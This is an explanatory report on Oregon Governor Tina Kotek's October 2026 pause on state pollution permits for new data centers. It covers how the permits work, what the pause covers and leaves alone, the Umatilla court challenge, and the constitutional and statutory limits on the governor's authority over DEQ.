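# Oregon's 2026 data center permit pause: the governor's legal authority, the court challenge and the Legislature's response

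## What is the pause, and what led to it?

Oregon's data center permit pause is a temporary halt on state air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers, which house the computer servers that run websites, streaming services, business software and artificial intelligence. Governor Tina Kotek ordered the pause on October 9, 2026, in a letter to Leah Feldon, director of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ). It lasts until July 2027. Most large data centers cannot be built without these permits, so the order works much like a moratorium, although the Legislature has not passed one.

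On November 11, the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County asked a circuit court judge to make DEQ resume work on the permits, arguing that Kotek overstepped her authority, as the public broadcaster OPB reported in *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026). As of December 6, 2026, no news outlet had reported a legislative vote on the pause. By late November, more than a dozen legislators had drafted or backed their own data center plans, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026), and Kotek had promised a bill without releasing its details.

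### The governor, the regulator and the counties

Kotek, a Democrat, spent the summer and fall of 2026 campaigning for re-election against Christine Drazan, a Republican state senator. In January, Kotek had convened the seven-member Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee to recommend policies. For months she said she would wait for its advice before settling on a statewide policy.

DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, runs programs for air, land and water quality. It told legislative budget writers that it has a budget of about $966 million and the equivalent of some 885 full-time staff. Around 2,500 sources of air pollution have DEQ permits. Oregon DEQ (2025) told a House committee that only around 100 of these are major sources, such as pulp mills and power plants. None of the major sources is a data center.

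The Environmental Quality Commission, an appointed board, oversees DEQ and adopts its rules. The director reports to the board at its meetings, as in Feldon's *Director's Report* (2026), and minutes from Oregon DEQ show that commissioners question the staff about bills and budgets. Kotek addressed her October letter to the director. Attorneys for the city and county stress that she did not amend, suspend or repeal any DEQ rule when she sent it.

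The Legislature meets next in January 2027. Kotek has said repeatedly that a true statewide moratorium would have to come from there.

The largest data centers are in Eastern Oregon, especially Umatilla and Morrow counties, about 200 miles from the capital, Salem. Ania Loyd, DEQ's regional air quality manager, counted 39 campuses with air permits across the state in *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* (2026). Sixteen are around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, and another 16 are in Hillsboro, the technology hub in the west of the state. Four are around Bend and Prineville, and three are in The Dalles, where Google has its data centers. A campus can hold four buildings, so counts of individual data centers are much higher. Morrow and Umatilla counties alone have more than 50, as Sierra reported in *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). The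 research firm ECOnorthwest has estimated that there are 144 statewide, but warned that the definition of a data center is loose.

Amazon began building data centers in the two counties about 15 years ago and owns most of those there now. The local governments that host the company have generally welcomed it. Umatilla County is now challenging Kotek's order in court, although the chair of its county commission, Dan Dorran, is one of the seven members of her committee listed on the State of Oregon's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee* page.

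### Why data centers became contentious

Oregon has drawn data centers for more than 20 years because it has no sales tax, a mild climate, fairly cheap electricity and generous property tax breaks for industry. The Oregon Department of Energy says the state's data center growth is now among the fastest in the country. Generative AI is driving much of the recent construction, though an Amazon manager would not tell legislators in September how many of the company's Oregon data centers are used for it.

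The first complaint is that data centers use a great deal of electricity, and households worry about paying for the power lines and plants that serve the centers. In 2025 the Legislature passed the POWER Act, which lets state regulators set separate rates for data centers and other very large users. Kotek's office credits the law with a 29% rate increase for data center companies served by the utility Portland General Electric and lower rates for its other customers.

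Water is a more pressing issue in eastern Oregon than elsewhere in the state because groundwater in the Lower Umatilla Basin has contained nitrate for years. DEQ's deputy water quality administrator, Mike Kucinski, noted in *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* (2026) that most Oregonians depend on groundwater, and DEQ reviews permits with that in mind. Jim Doherty, a rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, told Sierra that Amazon's water use could worsen the problem by concentrating the nitrate. Amazon told legislators that one of its data centers uses less water than local agriculture does, but that comparison doesn't address Doherty's concern about the nitrate left in the water.

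Diesel generators matter most to Kotek's later action because they are why a data center needs an air permit. Operators keep them as backup for when the grid fails. Loyd put the 2026 total at 2,482 large generators with a combined capacity of 6,328 megawatts, up from 135 megawatts in 2012 and more than double the 2020 capacity. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, soot and toxic compounds.

How much the generators run is in dispute. Non-emergency use, including testing and maintenance, is limited to 100 hours a year, and most permits set a lower limit. Loyd described typical use as a biweekly half-hour test plus a yearly test under load. If biweekly means every second week, the short tests total about 13 hours a year, close to the 12 hours that Amazon reported to legislators. Doherty believes Amazon runs its generators far longer. DEQ does not regulate emergency running at sites of this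 class, though a data center's total emissions must stay below 100 tons a year of the main regulated pollutants. Federal and state rules do not require filters or catalysts on emergency generators. In 2025 DEQ began offering a faster permit to operators who install all three available controls, but it had not issued one by July 2026.

Data centers will also get at least $450 million in property tax breaks in 2026, by The Oregonian's count. The head of the Legislative Revenue Office told lawmakers that the figure did not look unreasonable based on his own numbers. Much of the anger is about enterprise zones, a state program that exempts new industrial investment from local property tax. House Bill 4084 of 2026 shut new data centers out of the program until 90 days after the 2027 session ends, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development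 Statewide* (2026). Kotek first opposed the idea, but by the time she signed the bill, she was telling audiences that Oregon could not be a "cheap date" for the industry.

### July and August: one parcel in Salem

Other governments acted before Kotek did. On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order pausing discretionary state environmental permits for data centers able to draw 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) describes it as the first statewide moratorium of its kind. On July 27, the Hillsboro City Council approved a 120-day moratorium on new land-use applications for data centers, the first in Oregon.

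That same week residents of Salem learned that a California developer wanted to build a $5 billion data center in their city, partly on land that the state had agreed to sell. They took their anger to a city council meeting. On July 30 Kotek told the Department of Administrative Services, which handles state property, to terminate the contract for the roughly 32 acres at the Mill Creek Corporate Center. She called it a matter of making sure that state actions "reflect Oregon's values", in the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land for Proposed Salem Data Center*. (One later news report placed the intervention in March, but the governor's own announcement came on July 30.)

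The state was acting as a landowner backing out of a deal, and the limits of that role showed almost immediately. Dake's *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* (2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether Kotek could stop the project, or even whether her order fully canceled the sale. On July 31 the developer, Verrus, filed a land-use application with the city through a subsidiary, according to the City of Salem's *Topics of Interest* (2026). The new plan used privately owned land. w.media's *Verrus data center filing sidesteps land-sale block and looming moratorium* (2026) reported that it called for two one-story buildings with a combined footprint of 600,000 square feet, and that Verrus filed it days before the city council was due to discuss its own moratorium. OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026) reported that the council later voted unanimously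 to begin adopting one.

Pressure for statewide action was also growing. On August 4, Democratic lawmakers proposed a three-year moratorium on new large data centers. Oregon would have joined 15 other states with proposals for a pause in the past year (Baumhardt, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon*). But on August 6, States Newsroom reported that Kotek's advisory committee would not recommend a statewide moratorium (*Kotek data center advisors say no moratoriums, call for more state-local partnership*, 2026).

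On August 7, Kotek announced her support for moratoriums that cities and counties set for themselves, until the Legislature could consider a new legal framework in 2027. "Local governments are doing the right thing," she said in the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*. Her position now covered the whole state, but she had not ordered anything. Counties could still approve new data centers, and most of the counties with the largest ones wanted more.

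### September 8: all state land

A month later Kotek spoke at a rally outside the Capitol, where demonstrators were calling for a three-year halt. She had been cautious before, but now said she supported a statewide moratorium and wanted the Legislature to pass one in 2027, as KLCC reported in *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). She did not commit to three years.

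She also announced an order, effective immediately, for every state agency to stop work on any data center request it had not yet approved. The order covered requests to buy, lease or otherwise take over state property, to cross it under an easement or right-of-way, or to get a land-use permit. This state-land pause runs through July 1, 2027, or until the governor or the Legislature directs otherwise, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. She had withdrawn one parcel in July, but the new order applied, as she said at the rally, "everywhere in Oregon where the state owns the land."

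Some press accounts called this an executive order. Kotek's office described it as a direction to agencies, and her chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, sent it in a letter to agency heads the same day. Bogue told them to pause work immediately on any pending request and to send her a status report by September 14. The reports were to include any uncertainty about whether the agencies' work involved data centers, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026). The governor's staff evidently did not know how many projects the pause would affect, and a spokesman said the reports would help Kotek find out.

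The order does not seem to have stopped any projects. At the rally Kotek had described it as "what I can do right now under Oregon law," and by mid-October her office was saying that no state agency was considering a data center on state property. Local officials in eastern Oregon had expected as much. Morrow County's planner, Tamra Mabbott, did not think that any project planned in the county involved state land, and David Sykes, who chairs the county's board of commissioners, said that decisions about private property belonged to local government. Amazon was going ahead with a new project in the Boardman area, and DEQ had just opened public comment on its air permit.

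### October 9: the permits

The letter to Feldon went much further because data centers need air and water permits on private as well as public land. Kotek told DEQ to pause those permits for new and expanding data centers until July. She also told it to stop processing applications from cities and counties to renew or change their own wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the letter was a reply to the agency's update on its air permitting process. Kotek said she needed time to study the Advisory Committee's recommendations and the 2027 Legislature needed room to consider reforms. The pause could now affect the Boardman project, which the September order had not, because Feldon had yet to decide on its air permit.

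Kotek had announced each of the earlier steps herself, one of them in front of a cheering crowd, but she did not announce this one. The public learned of it on Tuesday, October 13, four days after she sent the letter, when Oregon Rural Action, a La Grande nonprofit that had been campaigning for a three-year moratorium, shared the news by email. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) reported that Kotek and Drazan held their final debate that evening and that the governor's public statements over the preceding days had been about immigrant communities and health care costs. OPB then obtained the exchange between Kotek and Feldon from the governor's office.

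Amazon complained that the directive was abrupt, and officials in Eastern and Central Oregon said they felt blindsided. On October 20, the Umatilla City Council declared an emergency over the money it expected to lose. Kotek's office replied that she had paused the permits "within the agency's administrative authority" (OPB, *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, the office had written that the state lacked the authority to enact a statewide moratorium.

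## What does the October letter stop, and what does it leave alone?

Kotek's letter stops short of a ban. Existing data centers keep their permits, cities and counties keep their role in land use decisions, and DEQ continues to work on new applications up to a point.

### The terms of the letter

The letter names four kinds of permit, according to *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line* (McNamara, 2026). Two are air permits. The Air Contaminant Discharge Permit is Oregon's own permit for sources of air pollution, and the Title V permit is a federal requirement for major sources. The other two are wastewater permits. A National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) permit allows the discharge of treated water to rivers and other surface water, and a Water Pollution Control Facility (WPCF) permit allows its discharge to land. The pause covers permits for both construction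 and operation.

OPB reported that Kotek had paused all air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers, but her office later referred to "certain" permits. The difference is probably small in practice, because the four kinds of permits McNamara lists cover both the exhaust from a data center's generators and the water it discharges.

The letter's second instruction is to stop processing requests from cities and counties about their own wastewater permits. This matters because several Oregon cities take data center wastewater into their sewers and treatment plants, and those plants also need DEQ permits.

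The pause ends on July 1, 2027, the same date as the state-land pause. Kotek wanted time to study the Advisory Committee's recommendations, which the committee had not finished. In mid-September the committee had issued a 20-page report of "preliminary learnings and questions", and the public had until October 24 to comment on it, as The Corvallis Advocate noted.

Kotek's stated reasons for the pause are the committee's advice and the coming legislative session, both of which concern policymaking. In the passages that news outlets have quoted, she does not say that any data center would break an air or water standard, or that DEQ's permits are too weak. Published accounts of the letter also do not mention a statute authorizing her to order the pause.

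The October 6 DEQ update that prompted the letter was about air permitting, but Kotek's reply also covered wastewater and the cities' own permits.

### Why a large data center needs an air permit

A large data center needs uninterrupted power. When the grid fails, the data center switches to batteries, which last about 10 minutes, and then to diesel generators (Ehrlich, 2026, *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon's air quality*). Hospitals and grocery stores also have diesel backup, but they need far less of it. The generators at OHSU, Oregon's public academic hospital system, can produce 18 megawatts, compared with about 3,700 at Amazon's 14 sites in the Lower Umatilla Basin.

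The generators that Loyd counted across the state average about 2.5 megawatts each. At that size, a data center drawing 100 megawatts needs about 40, not counting spares. PDX-4, an older Amazon site in Boardman, has 98 installed, according to Oregon DEQ.

Oregon's data centers hold DEQ's Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit as "synthetic minor" sources. Regulators first consider how much a site could emit without limits, and dozens of large diesel engines running all year could emit a great deal. The operator therefore accepts binding limits that keep the site below the 100-ton threshold for a major source. For example, non-emergency running is capped at 100 hours a year, or just over 1% of the time.

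This is why no Oregon data center is a major source, and why the letter's mention of Title V permits has little immediate effect. The mention does, however, prevent an operator from avoiding the pause by applying as a major source instead.

The process for getting the permit runs roughly as follows.

1. **The company applies.** The owner of an existing site who wants to add to it may need to change the permit it already has. Amazon Data Services, the Amazon company that runs the Boardman sites, got a permit for its PDX109 data center there in August 2021. It filed a construction notice the following February, which led to an application to modify the permit. An expansion can need DEQ's approval in the same way, even though the site has been running for years.

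2. **The company assesses the health risk.** Since 2018, new facilities have had to go through Cleaner Air Oregon, the state's program for toxic air pollution. DEQ reviews the company's assessment and can send it back. Older sites can face a review too: PDX-4 has operated since 2013, and Amazon submitted a revised risk assessment for it on December 12, 2025. DEQ approved it five days later.

3. **The company shows that the outdoor air will still meet standards.** DEQ has required this of new facilities since 2021. It is a separate test from the health assessment, which deals with toxic compounds.

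4. **DEQ writes a draft permit.** The draft caps the site's yearly emissions, including greenhouse gases, and sets an emission standard for each generator. It also limits running hours, fuel or both, and requires maintenance, testing and record-keeping.

5. **The public comments.** DEQ publishes the proposed permit and invites people to write in. For one Amazon site, known as PDX194, it took comments by email and post, according to the Hermiston Herald's *DEQ requests comments on air quality permit for Hermiston data center*. Residents can also ask for a hearing.

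6. **DEQ decides.** Until it issues the permit, the company cannot go ahead with the generators, and few large operators would build without them.

The finished permit does little to limit pollution from the generators in a long blackout, when they would pollute most. Oregon limits each campus to around 700,000 gallons of diesel a year, but DEQ's air quality administrator, Ali Mirzakhalili, told Ehrlich that Amazon would probably need more than that in an extended outage, and that "we're not going to stop that."

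Federal rules allow the generators to run for up to 50 of the 100 hours a year to relieve a strained grid, but Loyd said that most Oregon data centers are not permitted to do this. Ehrlich reported that none are.

### How the wastewater permits work

Data centers use water mainly to carry heat away. DEQ's first question is whether a site discharges any of it, and if so, where. Kucinski gave the Advisory Committee four options for a company that disposes of the water itself:

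| Where the water goes | Smaller discharges | Larger discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Land | WPCF general permit, up to 25,000 gallons a day | WPCF individual permit |
| Rivers and other surface water | NPDES general permit, up to 500,000 gallons a day | NPDES individual permit |

A general permit is a standard document that covers many facilities with similar discharges. DEQ writes an individual permit for a single site, which takes more work. Kucinski said the difficulties include the source of the water and the chemicals that operators add to it, and asked companies to come to DEQ early and with complete applications.

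Data centers can also send their wastewater to a city sewer, as some do in Portland, The Dalles, Hillsboro, Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla. The city is then responsible for approving the discharge, and has to consider how much water will arrive, how hot it will be and whether it needs extra treatment. These data centers may not need a wastewater permit from DEQ.

Kotek's second instruction restricts that route. At least until July, a city can't ask DEQ to change its own permit so that its treatment plant can take more data center water. The air permit is still the stronger barrier, because a city whose plant has spare capacity may not need to change its permit. In that case, only the missing air permit would hold up the data center.

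The wording of this instruction leaves some doubt about whether it covers routine renewals. A city that already takes data center wastewater will have to renew its permit at some point, even if it plans no new connections. By OPB's account, the instruction covers renewals meant "to accommodate data centers". That could mean only renewals that make room for new or larger data centers, or it could include a routine renewal in any of the six cities, including Portland, where data centers produce a small share of the wastewater.

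### DEQ keeps drafting until public comment

When the letter became public, it was unclear how DEQ would carry it out. Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action expected data center development to stop, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be."

DEQ has paused only part of its permitting process. Its spokesperson, Antony Sparrow, told OPB in November that staff keep working on a draft permit until it reaches the public comment stage, then stop. *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* (Megaw, 2026) reports that Umatilla's city manager, David Stockdale, had already heard much the same from the agency.

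DEQ is still doing the first four of the six steps above. A company can apply, submit its risk assessment, answer the agency's questions and get as far as a finished draft, but it cannot get a permit.

The pause delays the projects closest to approval the most, and companies have probably spent the most on those. A project that was ready for public comment in October 2026 loses nearly nine months, while one that would not have reached that stage before July 2027 anyway may lose no time.

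Megaw described four projects at different stages in the city of Umatilla: one about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another about halfway, and two under contract. The pause could affect the first two well before July. It may matter less for the other two, unless the developers lose interest. City officials say they fear the effects could last two years or more.

DEQ could also face a queue in July if staff keep drafting permits through the winter and spring, because several could be ready for public comment at once. Each would still need a comment period and a decision, so the first approvals after the pause would come some time after July 1.

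Sparrow's explanation fits individual permits best, because DEQ drafts those one site at a time. It is less clear where staff would stop with a general wastewater permit, which DEQ has already written. The explanation also seems to conflict with Kotek's instruction to stop processing the city requests, since drafting is a form of processing. OPB's report does not say whether DEQ treats those requests differently.

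### Amazon's Boardman permit

Amazon's planned hyperscale data center in Boardman is the clearest example of a project that the letter affected partway through permitting. DEQ had drafted the air permit and opened it to public comment in early September, a month before Kotek wrote to Feldon.

By mid-October, dozens of residents had asked DEQ in writing for an in-person hearing on the permit, and 700 people had signed a petition for one, according to Oregon Rural Action.

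The October letter has very likely halted Amazon's Boardman permit, because the application had already reached the stage at which DEQ's staff stop work. If Amazon applied today for a permit at another site, DEQ could process that application for months before reaching the same stage.

The pause probably also delays the hearing residents requested, since a hearing is part of public comment. If the pause ends on schedule, DEQ will still have to resolve that request, consider the comments and make a decision. Even if each step goes in Amazon's favor, the permit will come after July 1.

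Cleaner generators would not allow the project to resume. Amazon told Ehrlich that all of its new data centers will have generators with pollution controls, which can cut emissions by about 90%. Each generator can cost more than $1 million, almost twice the price of a standard one. DEQ's faster permit is meant to reward companies for choosing cleaner generators, but the reported terms of Kotek's letter make no exception for them.

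### What the pause leaves alone

The 39 campuses that already have air permits can keep operating and running their generators as before. A company that already has the permits for a project can presumably keep building it, since the letter is about permits that DEQ has not yet issued. The same reasoning suggests that an existing data center can renew its permit if it isn't expanding, although the published accounts don't address that case.

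The pause therefore does nothing about the existing pollution risk. Ehrlich used the permits to estimate that, in a blackout across the whole Lower Umatilla Basin, Amazon's generators would emit more diesel pollution in one hour than 38,000 semi-trucks driving for the same time. Amazon replied that the local utility had never lost power across its entire territory in 89 years. Two weeks later, a wildfire cut power across a neighboring utility's entire territory for about an hour.

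Oregon has not modeled this combined risk, though Washington State regulators are doing so for data center clusters there. The pause would give DEQ time for such a study, but Kotek does not appear to have asked for one.

Local land-use decisions also continue during the pause. A county can still approve a data center, but the developer would then have to wait for DEQ. On November 5, four weeks after the letter, Morrow County planning staff and Amazon representatives held an event in Boardman to explain how data centers work and how they are approved and zoned, according to OPB's *Morrow County data center growth brings both promotion and pushback* (2026). That same evening, residents of nearby Irrigon took their objections to their own planning commission.

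Local governments can also reject data centers. North Plains once considered setting aside 100 acres for them, but its city council has since voted unanimously to start work on a permanent ban, Megaw reported. Such a ban could outlast the permit pause.

The letter also does not affect a project that needs none of the four permits. OPB wrote that "most" hyperscale data centers could not be built without them, so there may be exceptions. A small data center that has little or no diesel backup and is connected to a city sewer might be one.

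Batteries could eventually be another way to avoid needing the air permit. Copia Power, a California company, wants to build a 237-megawatt battery storage site about six miles from Irrigon, and Morrow County was still reviewing its application in early November. Batteries burn no fuel, so the site should not need an air permit for diesel exhaust. Gus Peterson, a county commissioner, hopes the project will help data centers rely less on their generators. For now, operators use batteries to cover the few minutes before the diesel engines start.

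Copia has also taken steps toward a data center on federal land near Hermiston. The state-land pause does not apply there, but the permit pause would apply if the company plans to use diesel backup generators.

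## Where could the governor's power to give this order come from?

Kotek's office said the state had no authority to enact a moratorium, then defended the permit pause as a use of DEQ's "administrative authority". Both statements can be right only if pausing permits is different from enacting a moratorium and someone other than the Legislature has the power to pause them.

### How a pause differs from a moratorium

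Kotek's staff had apparently not ruled out in the earlier statements that she would do more on her own. The August release from the Oregon Governor's Office used "enact", a word for legislation, with the 2027 session in mind. The September release added that the state "currently" lacked the authority, but allowed for later "statewide action from the Governor's Office or the Legislature".

The permit pause seems to differ from a moratorium because it adds no new prohibition. A moratorium changes what the public may do, and a company that builds despite it breaks the law. Oregon already required permits for the generators and the wastewater, and Kotek told the officials who issue them to stop. On this view, she was managing a state agency's workload, which is ordinary executive work.

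The difference hardly matters to a company that needs one of those permits. OPB described the result as "what amounts to a statewide data center moratorium", and an Oregon Capital Chronicle report republished by The Corvallis Advocate also called it a moratorium in effect. However, the pause does not cover some work and approvals, all of which the Legislature could have stopped with a moratorium.

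But the pause is unusual for workload management. It singles out one industry and applies no matter how clean a project is. An agency might reasonably set applications aside because it is short of staff or waiting for air modeling, but Kotek's reasons were about policymaking.

The distinction is therefore real but small. It replaces the question of whether a governor can ban data centers with two narrower ones: whether the permitting statutes let DEQ hold back permits, and whether the governor may tell it to. Her office's own phrase also treats the authority as the agency's and the direction as the governor's.

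The earlier disclaimers from Kotek's office do not settle either question, because a governor cannot give up or acquire a legal power through a press release. Opponents can still quote them against her.

### What the constitution gives a governor

Article V of the Oregon Constitution gives the governor the chief executive power of the state. It requires the governor to "take care that the Laws be faithfully executed" (section 10) and to "transact all necessary business with the officers of government" (section 13). Section 13 also lets the governor require written information from administrative officers about their duties.

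The case for Kotek starts with the governor's title of "chief executive". DEQ is part of the executive branch, and someone has to coordinate the branch's agencies. Governors routinely set priorities for agencies through budgets, meetings and phone calls as well as formal orders. If a governor could not ask a regulator to take up one kind of work before another, the title would mean little.

Section 13 comes closer than any other part of Article V to covering the governor's letters to agencies. It fits the September land order well, since Kotek's chief of staff asked agency heads for written status reports. But telling an agency to stop issuing permits goes well beyond asking for information. The phrase "all necessary business" is vague enough that a court could read more into it, but it does not obviously include a power to give orders.

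The faithful-execution clause can also weaken the governor's case, because the laws she must see carried out include those on pollution permits. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kendall v. United States* (1838), after a postmaster general refused to pay some mail contractors the full sum that Congress had awarded them. The court said that the president's duty to execute the laws does not imply "a power to forbid their execution", and upheld an order of mandamus requiring the postmaster general to comply.

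*Kendall* interprets the federal constitution, so it does not bind an Oregon court interpreting the state constitution. Its facts were also simpler, because the postmaster general had no judgment left to exercise, while deciding an air permit requires considerable judgment. The case would help the city and county most if DEQ turned out to have a definite duty to act by a set deadline.

### Separation of powers

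Article III divides the government into legislative, executive and judicial departments, and it bars officials in one from exercising the functions of another unless the constitution expressly allows it. It describes the executive department as "including the administrative", which supports the view that agencies such as DEQ belong to the governor's branch.

In *Rooney v. Kulongoski* (1995), the Oregon Supreme Court applied the clause by asking whether one department has unduly burdened another in the other's own area, and whether one is performing the other's functions.

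Kotek would probably pass the first part, because her letter leaves the Legislature free to meet in January and end, extend or ignore the pause. The second part is harder for her. Deciding the order in which staff handle applications is administrative work, but denying an industry any permits until lawmakers have reconsidered the rules for it looks more like making state policy, which is normally the Legislature's job.

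Article I, section 22 of the Oregon Constitution may be more of a problem. It says that "the operation of the laws shall never be suspended" except by authority of the Legislature. Constitutions of this period commonly included such clauses, which originated in the English Parliament's disputes with kings who set statutes aside.

Whether the permit pause suspends a law depends on what the permitting laws require. If they require DEQ to decide a complete application within a set time, then stopping those decisions for nearly nine months comes close to suspending the laws for one industry. If they leave the timing to DEQ, the laws are still operating, but slowly. DEQ is still drafting permits, which helps the state's case because the program has not shut down altogether. The petition from Umatilla calls the order a "categorical suspension", but the constitutional argument would need more support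 than that label.

Kotek could have sought legislation before January by calling a special session. Article V, section 12 of the state constitution lets a governor do so on "extraordinary occasions", and Kotek had used it in 2025 for transportation funding. A moratorium passed in a special session would have had a firm legal basis, but a majority in both chambers would have had to vote for it shortly before an election.

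### What the environmental statutes provide

The statutes that set up DEQ are more specific than the constitution, and they put a board between the governor and the director. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 468* (2023) divides the powers as follows.

| Power over DEQ | Who holds it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing commissioners | Governor, with Senate confirmation | 468.010 |
| Removing commissioners | Governor | 468.010 |
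| Setting the department's policies | Environmental Quality Commission | 468.015 |
| Adopting rules and standards | Environmental Quality Commission | 468.020 |
| Appointing and dismissing the director | Environmental Quality Commission | 468.040 |
| Running the department and administering environmental law | Director, subject to the commission's policy direction | 468.045 |

Chapter 468 places DEQ in the "executive-administrative branch" but "under the Environmental Quality Commission", whose five members serve four-year terms. The department and its director are both subject to the commission's policy direction. The parallel sections do not mention policy direction from the governor.

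The state's lawyers could answer that the director has enough power to pause the permits herself. Section 468.045 makes Feldon administrative head of the department and lets her regulate "the assignment and performance of its business" in ways consistent with the law. DEQ may also take other steps "necessary, proper or desirable" to carry out its duties. If those powers cover a pause, Kotek's letter could be read as a strong request that Feldon chose to grant.

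DEQ's spokesperson told OPB that staff were following the governor's order. No published account of the pause mentions Feldon independently deciding to delay data center permits, or making findings to support that decision. If such a decision exists, it would make the state's case easier to defend.

The published accounts also don't mention a vote by the commission. This omission is strange because the commission has the clearest power to direct Feldon. Kotek could have asked its members to take up the pause at a public meeting. A formal rule would have taken longer, since chapter 468 normally requires a public hearing first. But the commission also has a separate power to set policy for DEQ.

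One part of chapter 468, section 468.115, does let the governor direct DEQ to act. When pollution poses an imminent and substantial danger to people's health, DEQ must order the polluter to stop if the governor tells it to. The order lasts up to 10 days, and the governor can renew it. The section covers pollution that is already happening, so it does not fit permits for generators that nobody has installed yet.

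Courts often infer from a provision like Section 468.115 that the Legislature knew how to give a governor direct power over an agency and would have done so elsewhere if it had meant to. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the section lets DEQ skip the usual procedures and act against a private company at once. Lawmakers may have wanted the governor's approval for such a drastic step without meaning to limit her influence over everyday matters.

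### Who can dismiss the director

Feldon's job does not depend directly on Kotek. The State of Oregon's *Executive Branch Agency Head & Board/Commission Appointment Requirements* (2025) shows that the commission appointed her, without Senate confirmation, and quotes the statute under which she serves "at the pleasure of the commission". In a 2013 table from Oregon DEQ, the entry for the director's position reads, "Governor does not have removal power."

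The same table lists the director of the Oregon Health Authority, by contrast, as serving at the governor's pleasure. In 2025 the Legislature moved several agencies closer to that model, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Gov. Kotek Gets More Power to Hire and Fire*. For example, Senate Bill 1051, which Kotek signed on July 17, 2025, lets the governor, instead of the State Board of Forestry, appoint the State Forester, subject to Senate confirmation, according to Plural's *SB 1051* (2025).

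*Senate Bill 998* (2025), sponsored by Republican Senator Daniel Bonham, would have made a similar change at DEQ by having the governor choose its director and the Senate approve the choice. It did not become law. Oregon DEQ's 2026 summary of the commission's duties, which cites the 2025 statutes, still includes appointing the director and giving her policy direction.

A court could read the failed bill as a sign that lawmakers wanted DEQ to stay independent of the governor, but this is weak evidence because bills fail for many reasons, including lack of time. The existing statute, which already puts the commission in charge, is much stronger evidence.

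In practice, the governor has considerable leverage over the director. Kotek can remove commissioners, and section 468.010 does not require her to give a reason. She could replace them with people who would dismiss a director who ignored her, although the Senate would have to confirm her choices. Feldon presumably knows this. According to the Oregon Legislature, legislators' discussion of the State Forester bill included the supervision of agency directors "regardless of appointment process", so they evidently understood that governors supervise directors they did not appoint.

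Leverage is different from legal authority. If Feldon had refused the request, Kotek could not have fired her immediately. DEQ stopped because of the letter, but it still has to show that stopping was lawful. If a judge finds that the law required DEQ to decide an application, Feldon will not be able to defend the delay by saying that the governor told her to wait.

### A letter or an executive order

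Kotek could have issued a formal executive order, as she regularly does. The Corvallis Advocate noted that she signed one on health care costs on October 13, the day the permit letter became public. Another order directed agencies to speed up renewable energy permits so that wind and solar projects could start construction by July 4, 2026, and keep federal tax credits worth 30% to 50% of the cost of most projects, according to a question-and-answer sheet from Oregon DEQ. That order had an expiration date because of the federal deadline.

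Kotek did not announce that she had written to DEQ's director to get the agency to stop approving data centers. By contrast, her administration published and explained the order she issued to make agencies approve energy projects faster.

An Oregon executive order has a number, the governor's signature and the secretary of state's attestation, and it usually opens by setting out the facts and legal authority behind it. A letter needs none of these. But these formalities do not expand the governor's authority. A letter within her authority can be lawful, and an executive order outside it is no more valid than a letter would be.

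Kotek's use of a letter rather than a formal order may matter under one Oregon law, the Administrative Procedures Act, which sets the procedure for adopting rules. The act's definition of a rule excludes "executive orders of the Governor" but has no matching exclusion for a governor's letters. If Kotek had issued a formal order, she could have cited that exclusion to defend at least her own part in the pause against a claim that it was a rule adopted without the required procedure. The exclusion would not necessarily protect what DEQ did in response. The act also excludes internal management directives, but only those that do not substantially affect the public, and a nine-month stop on an industry's permits would be hard to fit into that category.

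News accounts of the dispute do not cite any Oregon appellate decision about a governor ordering an agency to stop issuing a whole class of permits. The nearest comparison is Executive Order 20-04, in which Governor Kate Brown directed agencies to use their existing powers to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. She issued it in March 2020, after Republican walkouts had killed a climate bill. The Environmental Quality Commission, which is also involved in the current dispute, then adopted limits on emissions from fossil fuels through a formal rulemaking in 2021.

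Gas utilities and oil companies sued, and in December 2023 the Oregon Court of Appeals struck the program down because the commission had left out written disclosures that a statute required when proposing the rules. The decision did not depend on whether Brown could tell agencies to act on climate change, and her order did not excuse the commission from following the procedure set by the Legislature.

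That history helps both sides a little. It shows that an Oregon governor can start a major environmental policy by directing agencies, even just after the Legislature has failed to pass one. But Brown's order was public and the commission carried it out by adopting rules, with notice and hearings, while Kotek's letter went straight to the director and took effect without notice or hearings.

### The emergency powers Kotek did not use

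At the September 8 rally, protesters shouted for Kotek to declare a state of emergency over data centers, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield. She announced the state-land pause instead.

Declaring a state of emergency would have given the governor much more power. Under chapter 401 of Oregon's statutes, a governor who has declared one has "complete authority over all executive agencies of state government" and can suspend an agency's rules if following them would hinder the emergency response. That authority would largely settle whether she or the commission directs DEQ.

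The grant of emergency authority is also a problem for the letter. If a governor gains complete authority over agencies during an emergency, she presumably has less at other times. The statute does not specify how much less, but it would be odd for lawmakers to grant governors an emergency power they already had.

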